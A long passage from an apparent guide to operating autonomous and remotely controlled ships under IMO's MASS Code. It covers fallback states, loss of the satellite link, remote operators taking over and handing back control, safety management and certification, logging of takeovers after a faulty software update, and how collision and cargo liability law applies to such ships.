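Stopping a ship in a traffic lane can create a new danger by giving the crew of a ship behind it less time to react. Suppose the example ship is making 12 knots and another ship follows two miles behind at 15 knots. The gap closes at 3 knots, so the other crew has 40 minutes to react. With the same two-mile gap, they would have about 13 minutes if the example ship were making 6 knots, and 8 minutes if it were stationary.

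Other crews may also misunderstand a stopped ship. Under COLREG, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of an exceptional circumstance shows two red lights at night, one above the other. A ship that has stopped because its software cannot handle the situation may still have a working engine and rudder. If someone ashore can use them, the ship probably does not qualify for the signal and still has to give way when the rules require it. If the link to shore has also failed, the ship probably does qualify, and something aboard has to switch on the lights.

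COLREG also tells ships to avoid anchoring in a traffic lane as far as practicable. A better fallback is usually to keep moving slowly in the direction of the traffic, then leave at the end of the lane or at a small angle to the side. The ship must still be able to avoid collisions while doing this. If the software is losing track of other ships, a person has to steer. If nobody can, stopping and warning everyone nearby may be less dangerous than continuing.

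A ship drifting near a lee shore, a coast the wind is blowing towards, can run aground. Suppose the example ship loses its engine three miles from such a coast and drifts towards it at two knots. It will reach the shore in 90 minutes. A tug 20 miles away that can make 12 knots needs 100 minutes to arrive, and then has to connect a towline. If the operator spends half an hour trying to restart the engine before calling the tug, the tug will arrive 40 minutes after the ship has grounded.

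Anchoring could save the ship if the water is shallow enough and the seabed holds the anchor. Chapter 23 of the Code calls for anchoring arrangements that work remotely or automatically during fallback states and emergencies. It also extends the SOLAS rules on emergency towing arrangements from large tankers to all ships under the Code. The towing gear should also work remotely or automatically if there is no other fast way to deploy it, since there may be nobody aboard to pass a line to the tug.

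Under the Code, a fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. No single response can do this along a whole route. The ship's certificate record can list different fallback states for different phases of the voyage. For the example ship, these states might look like this.

| Part of the route | First fallback state | Main danger to avoid |
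|---|---|---|
| Harbour approach | Go to a waiting area outside the channel | Blocking the channel |
| Traffic lane | Continue slowly with the traffic and leave at a planned exit | Ships coming from behind |
| Open water | Slow down and circle within a checked area | Drifting out of the checked area |
| Near a lee shore | Head slowly out to sea | Running aground |

Every entry needs a working engine, and most need a working rudder, so the company also has to prepare a response for losing either one.

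### When the link fails first

A remote operator needs a connection to the ship to do any of this. Under chapter 17 of the Code, a single failure in the system should not reduce the connection's capacity. The example ship has only one satellite link once it is beyond the range of its mobile link, so it needs a second satellite link there, preferably with a separate antenna, power supply and provider.

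Even then, bad weather or interference could weaken both links. The Code calls for a scheme that gives the most important data priority when capacity falls. Video takes up far more capacity than override commands and alerts, so the operator might lose the video first and still be able to steer. Manual steering would then be risky, because the operator could turn the ship without seeing what lay in its path. Ordering the ship into a fallback state would usually be safer.

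If the connection fails completely while the software is steering normally, the ship can wait the 30 seconds set in its limits and then start the fallback state stored aboard. A failure during a takeover is harder to handle. Suppose the link drops just after the operator has turned the rudder to avoid the fishing boats. If the rudder stays where it is and the ship turns 30 degrees every 40 seconds, it will turn more than 20 degrees in those 30 seconds and then continue in a circle.

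Giving control back to the navigation software would stop the circling, but the operator took over because the software had failed to detect the boats. The software might return to its planned route and steer the ship into the nets. The ship's system therefore needs to record that a person overrode the software and, ideally, why. A suitable response would be for the ship to slow down and hold a heading that the operator had marked as safe before starting the turn. The Code's provision for several independent fallback states would support this design.

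After the link fails, the people ashore should know which fallback state the ship has entered and where it ought to be. If it has to travel five miles to a waiting area at six knots, it should arrive in 50 minutes. The operator can ask the coastal traffic service to follow it on radar and warn other ships. If the ship does not turn towards the area as expected, the centre should activate the contingency plan without waiting for the 50 minutes to pass.

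In case the fault is at the centre, Øie and colleagues recommend a backup workstation at another location or a portable device that provides essential control, including the ability to put the ships into a minimum risk condition. Such a device could protect ships if the centre lost power or caught fire, but it would also give an attacker another way in.

The Code has separate provisions for an attack on the centre. There should be a way to isolate the centre's communications and controls, after which the ship enters a fallback state or another secure location takes control. The compromised centre should reconnect only after someone has confirmed that it is secure. If the connection returns during such an incident, the operator should therefore not treat that as permission to resume control.

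### Telling others

The operator should tell the master and any colleague who may have to take over other ships, then warn nearby vessels and the coastal traffic service. A useful radio message includes the ship's name and position, what the ship is about to do and how much room it needs. For example, the operator might say that the ship is slowing to six knots and turning east, and that other vessels need to stay a mile away. Other crews would not know how to respond if the operator reported only "a system problem".

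When the McCain's crew thought they had lost steering, they did not warn nearby ships, although their emergency procedure required it. The collision came about three minutes after the helmsman's report. A warning might not have prevented it, but it would have given the tanker's crew a reason to slow down or watch the destroyer more closely.

Crews on other vessels may be the first to notice that something is wrong. At about 20:42, almost two hours before the Royal Majesty grounded, people on a fishing boat radioed the cruise ship because it was in an area that large cruise ships seldom used. The call, in English, did not sound urgent, and the fishing crews discussed the ship's location among themselves in Portuguese. The NTSB could not determine whether the ship's second officer heard them.

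Under the Code, the remote control station should let operators monitor radio messages that the ship receives and reply through the ship. A fisherman who sees a container ship heading for his nets can then reach a person, even one 200 miles away. If the ship has no link to the station, no one answers his call. The company could equip the ship to broadcast a recorded warning when this happens, with a telephone number for the remote operations centre.

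If the ship is in danger, the operator should call the coastguard early. After the Royal Majesty grounded, 45 minutes passed before its first contact with the US Coast Guard, which called the ship after a passenger had phoned for help. The Coast Guard accepted the delay as reasonable, and the master said he had been about to call. A remote operator has less reason to wait, because there may be nobody aboard who can inspect the damage.

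### Returning control to the software

The company has tested how the ship leaves a fallback state, but the operator still has to judge whether the original problem has gone, since an alert may have stopped only because someone silenced it.

The Royal Majesty's officers had learned from earlier GPS interruptions to switch the autopilot to steering a fixed course before acknowledging the position alarm. If they acknowledged the alarm first, the autopilot accepted the wrong position and the map on the radar display jumped around. An operator of the example ship needs to know whether acknowledging an alert only stops the sound or also changes how the ship steers.

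Before the software resumes, the operator should be able to explain

- what went wrong and what has changed since;
- which independent source now agrees with the software;
- which limits apply if part of the system is still faulty;
- who will watch the ship during the first minutes, and who has agreed to the change.

If nobody can explain the problem, the software should have less control than before. Suppose the radar lost several boats and then found them again without any repair. The operator could let the software follow the route in empty water but keep a person in charge of avoiding collisions until an engineer has examined the data. Someone should copy the recordings immediately, because the Code's minimum storage time is only 30 days.

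In the fishing exercise, the thermal camera is still unreliable after the ship has passed the fleet, and when a forward camera is out, the example ship may navigate autonomously only in daylight. If the operator takes control at two in the morning and there isn't enough light until half past five, someone has to steer for three and a half hours or take the ship to a safe waiting area. The operator cannot properly supervise a second ship while doing this, so a colleague has to take it over.

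## What the shipping company must do while the system is in service

Even when an operator takes over from the software and the incident ends safely, the company must find out why the takeover was needed. Otherwise the same fault may recur on a later voyage with a less alert operator on watch. Under IMO's MASS Code, this work is part of the ship's ordinary management and continues as long as the software is in service.

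### The safety management system

The Code builds on the safety management system that companies already run under the ISM Code. Under that system, crews report accidents, hazardous events and departures from procedure, and the company investigates them and corrects the causes. A designated person ashore monitors safety and can go directly to top management. The company holds a document of compliance, and each ship holds a safety management certificate. Auditors check whether people follow the written procedures.

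Chapter 11 of the MASS Code extends this system to autonomous and remotely operated functions. It sets out what the company should consider and leaves the details open.

| Chapter 11 provision | What the company might do for the example ship |
|---|---|
| Procedures for all foreseeable modes of operation | Write separate instructions for autonomous steering, remote steering and a crew on the bridge |
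| Resources, training and well-being | Pay for surprise exercises, relieve people on long night watches and support them after a frightening incident |
| Emergency plans that cover ship and shore | Keep one fire plan that assigns tasks to the harbour crew, the remote engineer and the master |
| Checks that the procedures work | Have an auditor sit through a night watch at the centre |
| The master's overriding authority | Put in writing that the master may slow or stop the ship without asking the commercial managers |

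A company could do all this and still have no procedure for an event nobody listed. A short general instruction would help: if the ship does something nobody on watch can explain, a person takes control, keeps the ship clear of danger and saves the recordings.

In an emergency, everyone involved should have access to the relevant data wherever they are, and the company should suspend operations if necessary. Republic of Korea and ICS's *Comments on document MSC 109/5* (2024) proposed three stages of emergency response, for a degraded state, a fallback state and an accident state, so that people would respond while the problem was still small. The adopted Code has no "accident state" and relies on contingency plans instead, but a company can still respond early. When the example ship loses a forward camera, the centre could check at once that a tug and a relief operator are available.

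The master's overriding authority may be harder to protect ashore. On a conventional ship, the master can depart from the company's procedures when safety requires it and is usually far from the people who sell the cargo space, but a master at a remote operations centre may work down the corridor from them. If managers can walk up to the master's desk and ask why the ship has slowed down, the written procedure should require them to wait until the ship is safe.

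### When another firm runs the remote operations centre

If the company runs the centre itself, auditors check it as part of the company's own system. If the flag administration agrees, a separate firm, which the Code calls a remote operation management company, can run the centre under its own safety management system, which supplements the ship's. The firm's certificates follow the ISM pattern.

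| Holder | Safety documents |
|---|---|
| Shipping company | Document of compliance |
| Ship | Safety management certificate and MASS safety certificate |
| Remote operations firm | Its own document of compliance |
| Each centre | A management certificate, and a remote operations centre certificate for every ship it operates |

A firm with one centre and five ships would therefore hold seven certificates. The shipping company should still make sure its own system works at the centre and document how the two firms divide the tasks, so it needs a contractual right to audit the centre and read its incident reports.

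Under the Code, the centre's certificate for each ship should make clear how the two safety management systems relate, but the model certificate has no field for this. IACS's *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) raised a related problem, proposing that the certificate confirm the approval of the centre itself, where the draft referred to the ship. The adopted form includes neither the draft's statement nor the one IACS proposed. It records that the centre passed its survey and can support the ship's functions.

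The two firms therefore have to settle the practical questions in their contract. They need to agree who

- installs updates at the centre and checks that they work with the ship's version;
- keeps the logs and pays for storing them;
- reports problems to the supplier and the flag administration;
- may restrict the ship's operation, and how quickly the other firm must comply.

The last item matters most when the master works for the remote operations firm. If the firm earns less whenever a ship stops, it has a reason to discourage the master from being cautious. A fee that does not depend on the hours sailed would remove that incentive.

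A centre can also lose its certificate for one ship while it operates others. The administration that issued the certificate should then review the ship's own certificate and any others it has issued to that centre. The Code does not extend this review to certificates from other administrations. If the centre operates five ships under three flags, the other two administrations might not learn of the problem unless the company tells them.

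### Changes that reopen the approval

The flag administration approves a particular ship with particular software, people and procedures. When any of these changes, the company has to work out whether the approval still applies.

| Change | What should follow under the Code |
|---|---|
| Any hardware, software, operational or management change | The company re-evaluates the concept of operations |
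| A change in assumptions, systems or equipment that alters the concept of operations | Assessors repeat the affected part of the risk assessment |
| A major modification, such as an update that may affect software compatibility, security and stability | Surveyors carry out an additional survey |
| Repairs after a serious failure | Surveyors carry out an additional survey |
| A new or removed centre on the ship's approved list | Surveyors carry out an additional survey of the ship |
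| A second ship at a centre approved for one | The administration may need to review its original assumptions |
| A change of flag | The new administration issues new certificates once it is satisfied |

Software updates are the hardest to classify. Suppose an update makes the example ship's tracker discard more weak radar echoes. The ship may now miss small boats that it used to detect, but the supplier could argue that the ship needs no survey because the software is still compatible, secure and stable. An administration could still require a survey, because the Code's list of major modifications is not exhaustive. The company would do better to agree in advance that any update affecting detection, collision avoidance or alerts counts as major.

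The document requirements have a similar gap. The Code's table of approval documents lists the risk assessment and task allocation summary among those to update when the approved concept changes during operation, but it lists test reports only for the original testing stage. An administration could therefore receive a revised safety argument with no new test results to support it. The company should send test results anyway, since the Code also calls for testing software throughout its life.

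A ship can sail under a provisional certificate before it has full approval. The administration may issue the certificate before the full-scale test if the individual systems have passed their tests and the administration has accepted any simulation results. The administration sets the period and area of the trial, and the company should provide extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. The example ship could sail for three months on one stretch of coast with officers on the bridge.

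Remote operators should help validate the system in realistic scenarios before certification, and the trial is a good time to involve them. "Certification" could include the provisional certificate, but it makes more sense to complete this work before the full certificate, because the operators would otherwise have to test the ship in real conditions before it was allowed to sail. The company should choose people who will stand the watches and have them work nights with a normal number of ships. The Code gives the operators no veto, so the company should record each objection and its answer where the administration can read both.

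### What to record

The Code's general rule is to log enough data for a complete record of the operation and to keep it for at least 30 days. The SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply. The centre needs tamper-proof storage for the data it sends, receives and uses.

Maritime UK's industry code of practice (2023) recommends recording both the remote operator's commands and the vessel's response, because some of the evidence originates ashore. If the example ship's operator orders ten degrees of rudder at 02:14:05, the ship receives the command at 02:14:06, and the rudder starts moving at 02:14:12, then six of the seven seconds of delay occurred aboard. An investigator with only the ship's log could not tell how long the command took to arrive.

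An earlier draft of the MASS Code was more specific about fallback events. A provision in square brackets, meaning that delegates had not agreed on it, called for automatic records of when the navigation system operated in a degraded state or carried out a fallback response. The ship and the centre would have stored these records as appropriate. Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom and IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) proposed deleting the provision because the general rule on logging largely covered it. The paper's explanation says the words "including entering a fallback state" were added to the general rule to close a possible gap, but the attached amended text does not include them.

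The adopted Code has neither the detailed provision nor those words. The general duty still covers fallback events in effect, because a log that omitted one would hardly be a complete record of the operation. But the Code omits the explicit instruction to record the time of each event and store it in both places. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, which covers data storage in automated road vehicles, lists time-stamped departures from the design domain and fallback responses among the events to record. A shipping company can write the same requirement into its contract with the supplier.

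The sponsors also suggested, again in brackets, letting port and coastal states request the logs, but the final text mentions only the flag administration and marine investigation authorities. If a coastal traffic service saw the example ship swerve unexpectedly three times without an accident, it might have to ask the company or the flag administration to share the data voluntarily.

If an operator watches the ship pass too close to a yacht and decides not to intervene, the log will contain no takeover. The company will learn about the near miss only if the operator reports it or someone searches the data for close passes. The MASS Code has no separate provision on near-miss reports, so the duty to collect them comes from the ISM Code. The Society of Maritime Industries' voluntary code does have a chapter on reporting accidents, incidents and near misses.

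### Three unexplained takeovers in a month

Suppose another firm runs the example ship's centre, and the supplier updates the navigation software on 28 August. In September, people take over from the software three times, although the ship gives no alert and wind, visibility and traffic are all within limits.

| Date | Who took over | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September, 01:40 | A remote operator | The ship held its course towards a small boat visible on camera |
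| 15 September, 22:50 | An officer aboard, leaving harbour | The ship turned towards an anchored yacht |
| 29 September, 03:15 | Another remote operator | A steady echo lay ahead on the radar, but the software listed no vessel |

The centre has records of two of these takeovers and the ship has a record of one, so neither firm will know about all three unless they share a register. If the company reviews the events on 4 October, a 30-day log will no longer cover the first takeover on 2 September, so that data will be lost unless someone copied it after the takeover.

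Three takeovers in a month might still be bad luck. If the ship previously averaged λ unexplained takeovers a month and they occurred independently, the chance of three or more in one month is

P = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2)

With one takeover every two months, λ is 0.5 and the chance of three or more in a month is about 1.4%. That is low for one ship, but a company with five such ships would see a month like this by chance about once every 14 months. The circumstances are stronger evidence than the count, because all three takeovers happened at night, involved a small vessel and came within five weeks of the update.

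The company should decide how to respond to such events before they occur. These thresholds are illustrative:

| Unexplained takeovers within 30 days | Response |
|---|---|
| One | Copy the logs from ship and shore, and ask the supplier for an explanation |
| Two | Have a remote operator approve every turn at night, and inform the flag administration |
| Three | Stop autonomous collision avoidance at night on every ship with the same software |

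Under these rules, the restriction would begin on 15 September, and an operator would already be watching the traffic when the third case arose. The company can always sail within narrower limits than its certificate allows, if the ship has an approved mode for doing so. Permanently changing who does what would alter the concept of operations and reopen part of the risk assessment.

Next, the supplier's engineers replay the radar data from all three nights through both versions of the software. The old version follows every boat, but the new one drops each within two minutes because the supplier had raised the threshold for weak echoes to reduce false alarms. The supplier had described this change in the release notes only as "improved clutter filtering".

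Restoring the old version is also a software change, so someone has to check that it still works with the centre's equipment and does not reopen a security hole. If the supplier offers a corrected version instead, the company can first run it on the recorded September data and then test it at sea while an operator approves every turn.

The sea trial has to be long enough that the fault would probably appear if it were still there. The fault appeared about once every ten nights. At that rate, there would be a 37% chance of ten nights without a problem, but only a 5% chance of thirty. The company should therefore plan for at least thirty nights in similar traffic, and count the cases in which the software would have gone wrong if the operator had not stepped in.

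Meanwhile, the operators can practise with the September recordings. They need to learn how the tracker's fault appeared on their screens, and later how the corrected version behaves differently. The company should also share its findings with the three people who took over, since people who never hear back have little reason to report the next oddity.

The company should also add the same evidence to the approval documents. Liam Talbot argues in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published by the marine engineers' professional institute IMarEST, that people should be able to trace each requirement to the functions that satisfy it, to the supporting evidence, and to whoever provides and accepts that evidence. If the example ship's documents claim that the tracker follows small boats from two miles, the company should record the September events beside the original test results. It should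 then send the corrected claim to the flag administration, even though the Code does not explicitly require it to report takeovers.

### What can stop the company from learning

In this example the supplier cooperated and the data was readable, but a company may receive a log that only the supplier's tools can open. The Code calls for software to be auditable but does not expressly give the company access to readable data. Maritime UK says the vessel owner owns the data at all times. But an owner who cannot decrypt the file can do little with it, and the owner may not be the company running the ship.

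The company has the most bargaining power before it buys the system, so the contract should require the supplier to provide a replay tool, answer safety questions by a set deadline, and let the company share data with investigators and the flag administration. The supplier has a legitimate interest in protecting its source code, but the company can investigate most takeovers without seeing the code. The company needs to know what the sensors received, which objects the software tracked, which risks it calculated and why it chose its course.

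Updates cause trouble when the people on watch still expect the old behaviour. An operator who has learned that the software always turns early for fishing boats may wait too long to intervene after an update makes it turn later. The supplier should describe each change in terms of what operators will see, and the company should be able to postpone an update until operators have practised with it. Security fixes may be too urgent to postpone, so it helps if the supplier delivers them separately from changes to navigation.

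Commercial pressure is strongest when the cause is still unknown. If the company stops autonomous collision avoidance for ten hours a night, one ship sailing every night needs a person for 70 hours a week, or 1.75 people on 40-hour weeks. Five such ships would need almost nine people. A centre is unlikely to have that many spare operators, so some ships would have to wait in port, and customers would complain, because of three incidents in which nobody was hurt. If the company sets thresholds in advance, managers will find it harder to explain the incidents away, particularly if lifting a restriction early requires the designated person's signature. A manager who overrules the restriction then has to leave a record, which could also count against the company in a later claim.

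Operators' willingness to report takeovers depends on how the company treats those who do. Scoring unnecessary takeovers in training can improve operators' judgement, but if the company uses similar scores to decide bonuses, operators may hesitate to intervene or keep quiet afterwards. The company can find unreported takeovers by comparing logs with reports. If the logs show nine takeovers in three months and operators reported only four, the company is missing more than half of the explanations. A fall in reports may then mean that operators have stopped trusting the reporting system, even though it looks like progress. The company can promise not to punish honest mistakes, but operators could stop believing that promise after a single public reprimand.

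Lessons also have to reach other companies, because their ships may carry the same software. Often only the supplier knows which companies use it, so the contract should require the supplier to warn every customer about a safety fault. IMO's accident reports are a poor substitute for these warnings. Bahamas, Canada and others' *Proposal for a new output to revise MSC-MEPC.3/Circ.4/Rev.1* (2026) criticises the reports' categories as too coarse in some areas and their approach to contributory factors as simplistic. A report in that format might record the September events only as "equipment failure" and omit their connection with the update.

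Talbot warns of further fragmentation if every company, supplier and regulator develops its own terms and methods. Until IMO agrees on a reporting template, companies could at least record the same few facts about every takeover: the time, the software version, the mode of operation, whether an alert sounded, what the person saw and what the investigation found.

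## When the company is legally liable

Suppose the example ship meets a tug towing a barge at night. As in the earlier example, the software takes them for two unconnected vessels and steers between them. The towline catches on the bow, and the barge swings into the ship's side and sinks. Seawater enters one of the ship's holds and ruins some of the cargo. Wind, visibility and traffic were within limits, every component worked as designed and no alert sounded. The remote operator on watch did not step in.

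In the example, the company owns the ship and issued the cargo documents. The tug's owner, who also owns the barge, will claim for the collision, and the cargo owners will claim for their goods. If the company loses, it will try to cap what it owes, recover part of it from the software supplier and have its insurers pay the rest. Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) points out that the MASS Code does not allocate liability, so courts have to apply older rules, which differ between countries. Most of the cases below are English, because many shipping contracts are governed by English law.

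### Fault in a collision

Most maritime nations divide collision losses according to the 1910 Collision Convention or similar national rules. Under the articles reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, if only one vessel is at fault, it pays for all the damage. If both are at fault, each pays in proportion to its fault. If the collision was accidental or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss.

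Suppose the tug's crew kept a poor lookout, and a court finds the container ship 60% at fault and the tug 40%. The company lost 4 million special drawing rights (SDR) and the tug's owner lost 10 million. This example uses SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, because the rules on limiting liability do too. The company owes the tug's owner 60% of 10 million, or 6 million SDR, and the tug's owner owes the company 40% of 4 million, or 1.6 million SDR. The company pays the difference, 4.4 million SDR.

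| Court's finding | Payment between the owners | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Only the container ship at fault | Company pays 10 million | 14 million |
| Container ship 60%, tug 40% | Company pays 4.4 million | 8.4 million |
| Both at fault, shares impossible to establish | Company pays 3 million | 7 million |
| Neither at fault, or cause in doubt | None | 4 million |
| Only the tug at fault | Company receives 4 million | Nothing |

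If the software's error does not count as fault and no person on the ship's side was careless, only the tug is at fault, and the company's cost falls from 8.4 million to nothing.

### Whether software can be at fault

Countries disagree on when a company is legally liable, according to *Measures to Address Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2024), a paper that the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, submitted to IMO's Legal Committee. In most countries, courts look for a person who was careless. Under the English doctrine of inevitable accident, a defendant escapes liability by showing that reasonable care could not have avoided the loss. Legal systems derived from the Napoleonic Code accept that an object can be "at fault", meaning defective, even if its owner could not have known about the defect. Some courts already treat a ship's hidden defects as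 faults of the vessel under the 1910 Convention.

The Convention's wording allows this second view because it refers to the fault of the vessels and does not mention a negligent master or crew. The Comité Maritime International's *Report of the CMI IWG Sub-Group on MASS and Collisions* (2025) notes that the need for human negligence is only an interpretation of the text. One suggestion in the report is to ask whether the ship's speed, course and turns were what the industry and society are entitled to expect. The example ship would fail that test, because a competently navigated ship does not pass between a tug and its tow.

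This reading is better for the tug's owner, who was harmed by the ship and cannot find out which programmer made which choice. However, the same specialists observed that fault implies someone could and should have acted differently. A court that starts from that idea may still insist on identifying a careless person.

In the example, the ship's camera showed three white lights in a vertical line, which mark a vessel with a tow longer than 200 metres. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should be prepared to take over, so the operator was probably careless not to look. If the company had told the operator to supervise five ships and respond only to alerts, the company may have been careless in giving that instruction. The Comité Maritime International notes that an operator's negligence may be smaller, or disappear, if the ship sends wrong or incomplete information. It would therefore matter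 whether the camera picture was already on the operator's screen or took three clicks to open.

A company cannot avoid this liability by hiring another firm to run the remote operations centre. The Comité thinks it would be a major change to maritime law if an owner could escape liability for navigation by contracting out control of the ship. Software developers and shipyards, however, are usually too far from the daily running of the ship for the company to be liable for their mistakes as it is for a crew's.

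*Collision liability and autonomous ships seeking fault in the distance*, published by the International Union of Marine Insurance, predicted that courts would look for fault in how a company manages its ships rather than in how they are navigated. Without people navigating, a breach of the collision regulations would no longer indicate negligence, and courts would have to judge the company against much vaguer duties. Their decisions would diverge, although the 1910 Convention was meant to make them uniform. The prediction is somewhat weaker now because the MASS Code keeps a human master responsible for every ship. It still applies to stretches of a voyage where the company lets the software navigate and expects people to act only if the software calls them.

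The court may decide the case on the evidence before it reaches the legal theory. If the logs are missing and nobody can establish the cause, each side bears its own loss, which would favour a company whose software was to blame. The Convention also forbids legal presumptions of fault, so a country could not presume that the autonomous ship caused the collision. But judges may still draw conclusions from the facts. If the ship steered across a visible towline, the company will have to explain why, and a judge will be less willing to believe the explanation if the company let the recording expire after 30 days.

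The specialists thought that an unidentified programming error could lead to a 50/50 split of liability. That fits the Convention only if both vessels were at fault and the court cannot establish each vessel's share of the fault. One passage in their report suggests an equal split even when neither vessel was at fault, which is hard to reconcile with the Convention's article on accidental collisions.

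### The MASS Code as a standard of care

A court needs a standard to decide whether the company or its operator was careless. The MASS Code is voluntary, so failing to follow it is unlawful in itself only if the flag administration has made it a condition of the ship's approval. But courts can use non-binding guidance as evidence of what a careful company does. Carey (2026), in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, notes that courts assess passage planning against IMO's passage planning guidelines, which are themselves a resolution. Carey expects courts to assess remote operations centres against the MASS Code in the same way.

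That seems likely, but provisions such as the one on "ample time" for a takeover will often be too vague to decide a case. The company's own documents may be more useful to the tug's owner. If the concept of operations allows 12 ships within six miles and the software was navigating among 15, the company has broken a limit it had itself declared necessary.

Following the Code would not be a complete defence either. In The Eurasian Dream, a case about a fire on a car carrier, the judge held that satisfying SOLAS on one point did not necessarily amount to due diligence, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual. Industry practice is relevant, but a company can be negligent even if every other company is too. The required fitness of a ship also increases with knowledge of shipbuilding and navigation, as the High Court of Australia held in The Bunga Seroja (1998). If companies report during the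 experience-building phase that trackers mistake tows for separate vessels, a company that ignores those reports will be in a weaker position than one that had an accident before anyone knew of the problem.

Courts could also set the standard too high. The specialists advising the Comité thought the standard should not be much higher than for conventional ships, because one that no company could meet would amount to liability without fault.

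### An event nobody foresaw

Foreseeability depends on what a reasonably careful company would have found out. The company will argue that nobody foresaw the software's mistake, but tows are not unforeseeable just because the designers left them off their list. Tugs tow barges along many coasts, the collision regulations prescribe lights for them, and any local master could have mentioned them during the risk assessment.

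The company also chose where and when to use the system. Even if it could not have corrected the software, it could have kept an officer on the bridge, had an operator approve each turn at night or used the system only in less busy waters. These options weaken the argument that it had no alternative. That argument would be more convincing if the company had tested the system with tows, found no problem and then met a combination of conditions that the tests could not reasonably have covered.

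An unforeseeable event can still excuse the company. If the ship hits a steel container floating just below the surface on a dark night, a careful officer on the bridge would probably have missed it too, so having software in charge made no difference. But if a conventional crew would have avoided the accident easily, the company has to explain why it thought the ship could operate without such a crew. This comparison does not determine liability by itself. The specialists warned that holding a company liable merely because a crew might have prevented the loss is hard to reconcile with a convention based on fault.

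### Seaworthiness and an untrained crew

Cargo owners' claims usually fall under the Hague or Hague-Visby Rules, which apply to most bills of lading, the documents that record the terms on which a ship carries goods. Both sets of rules require the company to use due diligence, meaning reasonable care and skill, to make the ship seaworthy by the start of the voyage. The company is not liable for the crew's negligent navigation after that, unless the loss resulted from unseaworthiness that due diligence would have prevented.

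If the ruined goods were worth 1 million, the cargo owners could recover only 400,000 from the tug's owner, because article 4 of the 1910 Convention limits their claim to the tug's 40% share. In *The Collision Convention 1910*, Rares proposes abolishing this limit. The cargo owners would have to claim the other 600,000 from the company, which would reply that negligent navigation caused the loss. To defeat this defence, they would need to show that the ship was unseaworthy when it left port.

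The Eurasian Dream (2002) shows how poor training can make a ship unseaworthy. In July 1998 the ship was unloading cars in Sharjah. Dockworkers were refuelling some vehicles and jump-starting others in the same area, and the crew did not stop them. A fire began when someone poured petrol into the carburettor of a car that would not start. It was small at first, but nobody used an extinguisher, and it destroyed or damaged the ship and its cargo.

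According to the digest in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the master and crew did not know the particular dangers of carrying cars and had not been trained or drilled to respond quickly. They had too few radios, and some extinguishers were defective. The ship carried a lot of irrelevant and outdated paperwork but no concise fire manual written for it. The court held that a reasonably prudent owner who knew all this would not have let the ship sail with that master and crew. The carrier was liable even though the dockworkers had started the fire, because a properly trained and equipped crew could have kept it from spreading.

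The master also needed to know this ship and its hazards, so certificates alone were not enough. In an earlier case, decided in 1924, the owners of the Clan Gordon received the builders' advice on ballast but did not pass it to the master. He emptied two tanks and the ship capsized. The House of Lords held that withholding such information could make an otherwise skilled master unfit to command.

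The example company would be in a similar position if the supplier had warned that the tracker could not recognise tows and the warning never reached the remote operators. It would also be vulnerable if the operators' training covered only failures that set off an alarm. Both the MASS Code and the company's safety management system require it to train them, so the cargo owners would ask for records of drills and familiarisation. If the operators had practised spotting errors that set off no alarm and the operator in this case simply failed to look, that would be negligence at sea, for which the company is not liable to the cargo owners.

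Carelessness can be hard to distinguish from incompetence. In the Admiralty Court's *Unity Ship Group S.A. v Euroins Insurance JSC* (2026), known as The Happy Aras, a ship had run aground off Turkey. *Court decision* (Gidman and Moysiadi, 2026) reports that the master had failed to keep a proper lookout or follow the passage plan. The court found him incompetent and the ship therefore unseaworthy, but stressed that incompetence is not the same as negligence. Even several mistakes do not necessarily prove incompetence, but a pattern of failures can. Records of how an operator behaved in earlier exercises could therefore help either side.

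### A defective plan and a duty that cannot be delegated

The container ship CMA CGM Libra ran aground while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen in 2011. An official notice had warned that the water outside the marked fairway was shallower than the charts showed. The officers did not record the warning on the passage plan or the working chart, and the master left the fairway and hit a shoal. The shipowners then asked the cargo owners to contribute to the cost of saving the ship, under the system of general average. Some refused, arguing that the defective plan had made the ship unseaworthy.

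The owners replied that planning a route is navigation and that they had done their part by providing a sound ship, the right charts and a qualified crew. They lost in all three courts. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a defective passage plan can make a ship unseaworthy, even if the defect is also a navigational error. The master and officers had prepared the plan on the owners' behalf before the voyage, so their lack of care counted as the owners' own. The exemption for negligent navigation did not protect the owners, because it does not excuse a failure to make the ship seaworthy.

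On the example ship, the software may draft the voyage plan, but the master must approve it. If the plan sends the ship through an area where tows are common without restricting autonomous steering there, the cargo owners can argue that the plan was defective at departure. The master works for another firm, but Carey argues that an outside operator of the remote centre would count as the carrier's agent or servant, so the company remains responsible for that firm's care in making the ship seaworthy.

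She also argues that the centre must be seaworthy, meaning that it must have competent staff, secure systems and backups. Other lawyers dispute that a shore centre is equivalent to a bridge. However, it would be odd to require an owner to provide a working steering wheel but not a working control desk in its place. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, the duty applies only up to the start of the voyage. If the centre first loses power two days later, the question is whether it had adequate backup power when the ship sailed.

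The company could also argue that the software merely navigated badly. The Maritime Executive's *Will owners of autonomous ships be liable for autonomous mistakes* reports a suggestion by Sir Nigel Teare, the trial judge in the CMA CGM Libra case, that an AI navigator might be the legal equivalent of a watch officer. Its mistake at sea would then fall under the exemption for navigational errors. But the exemption refers to the master, crew, pilot and the carrier's servants, and software is none of these. The software's inability to recognise a tow also existed before the ship left port. After the CMA CGM Libra judgment, the exemption will not protect the company if the error came from a defect that due diligence would have revealed.

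If the cargo owners prove unseaworthiness, the company must prove due diligence. Its best defence is that the fault was hidden. In The Muncaster Castle (1961), a repair firm's fitter failed to tighten the nuts on some valve covers, and seawater damaged the cargo. The House of Lords held the carrier liable even though it had chosen a reputable firm. But Lord Radcliffe said a carrier is not to blame for bad work done before the ship came under its control if a careful inspection would not have revealed it.

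This distinction could matter a lot for software. If the fault was in the original system when the company took delivery of the ship, and thorough testing would not have revealed it, the company has a defence. If the supplier introduced the fault in an update two years later, the supplier was arguably working on the ship for the company, as the fitter was. The company might then be liable for the programmer's carelessness even if it could not have checked the code.

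### The right to limit liability

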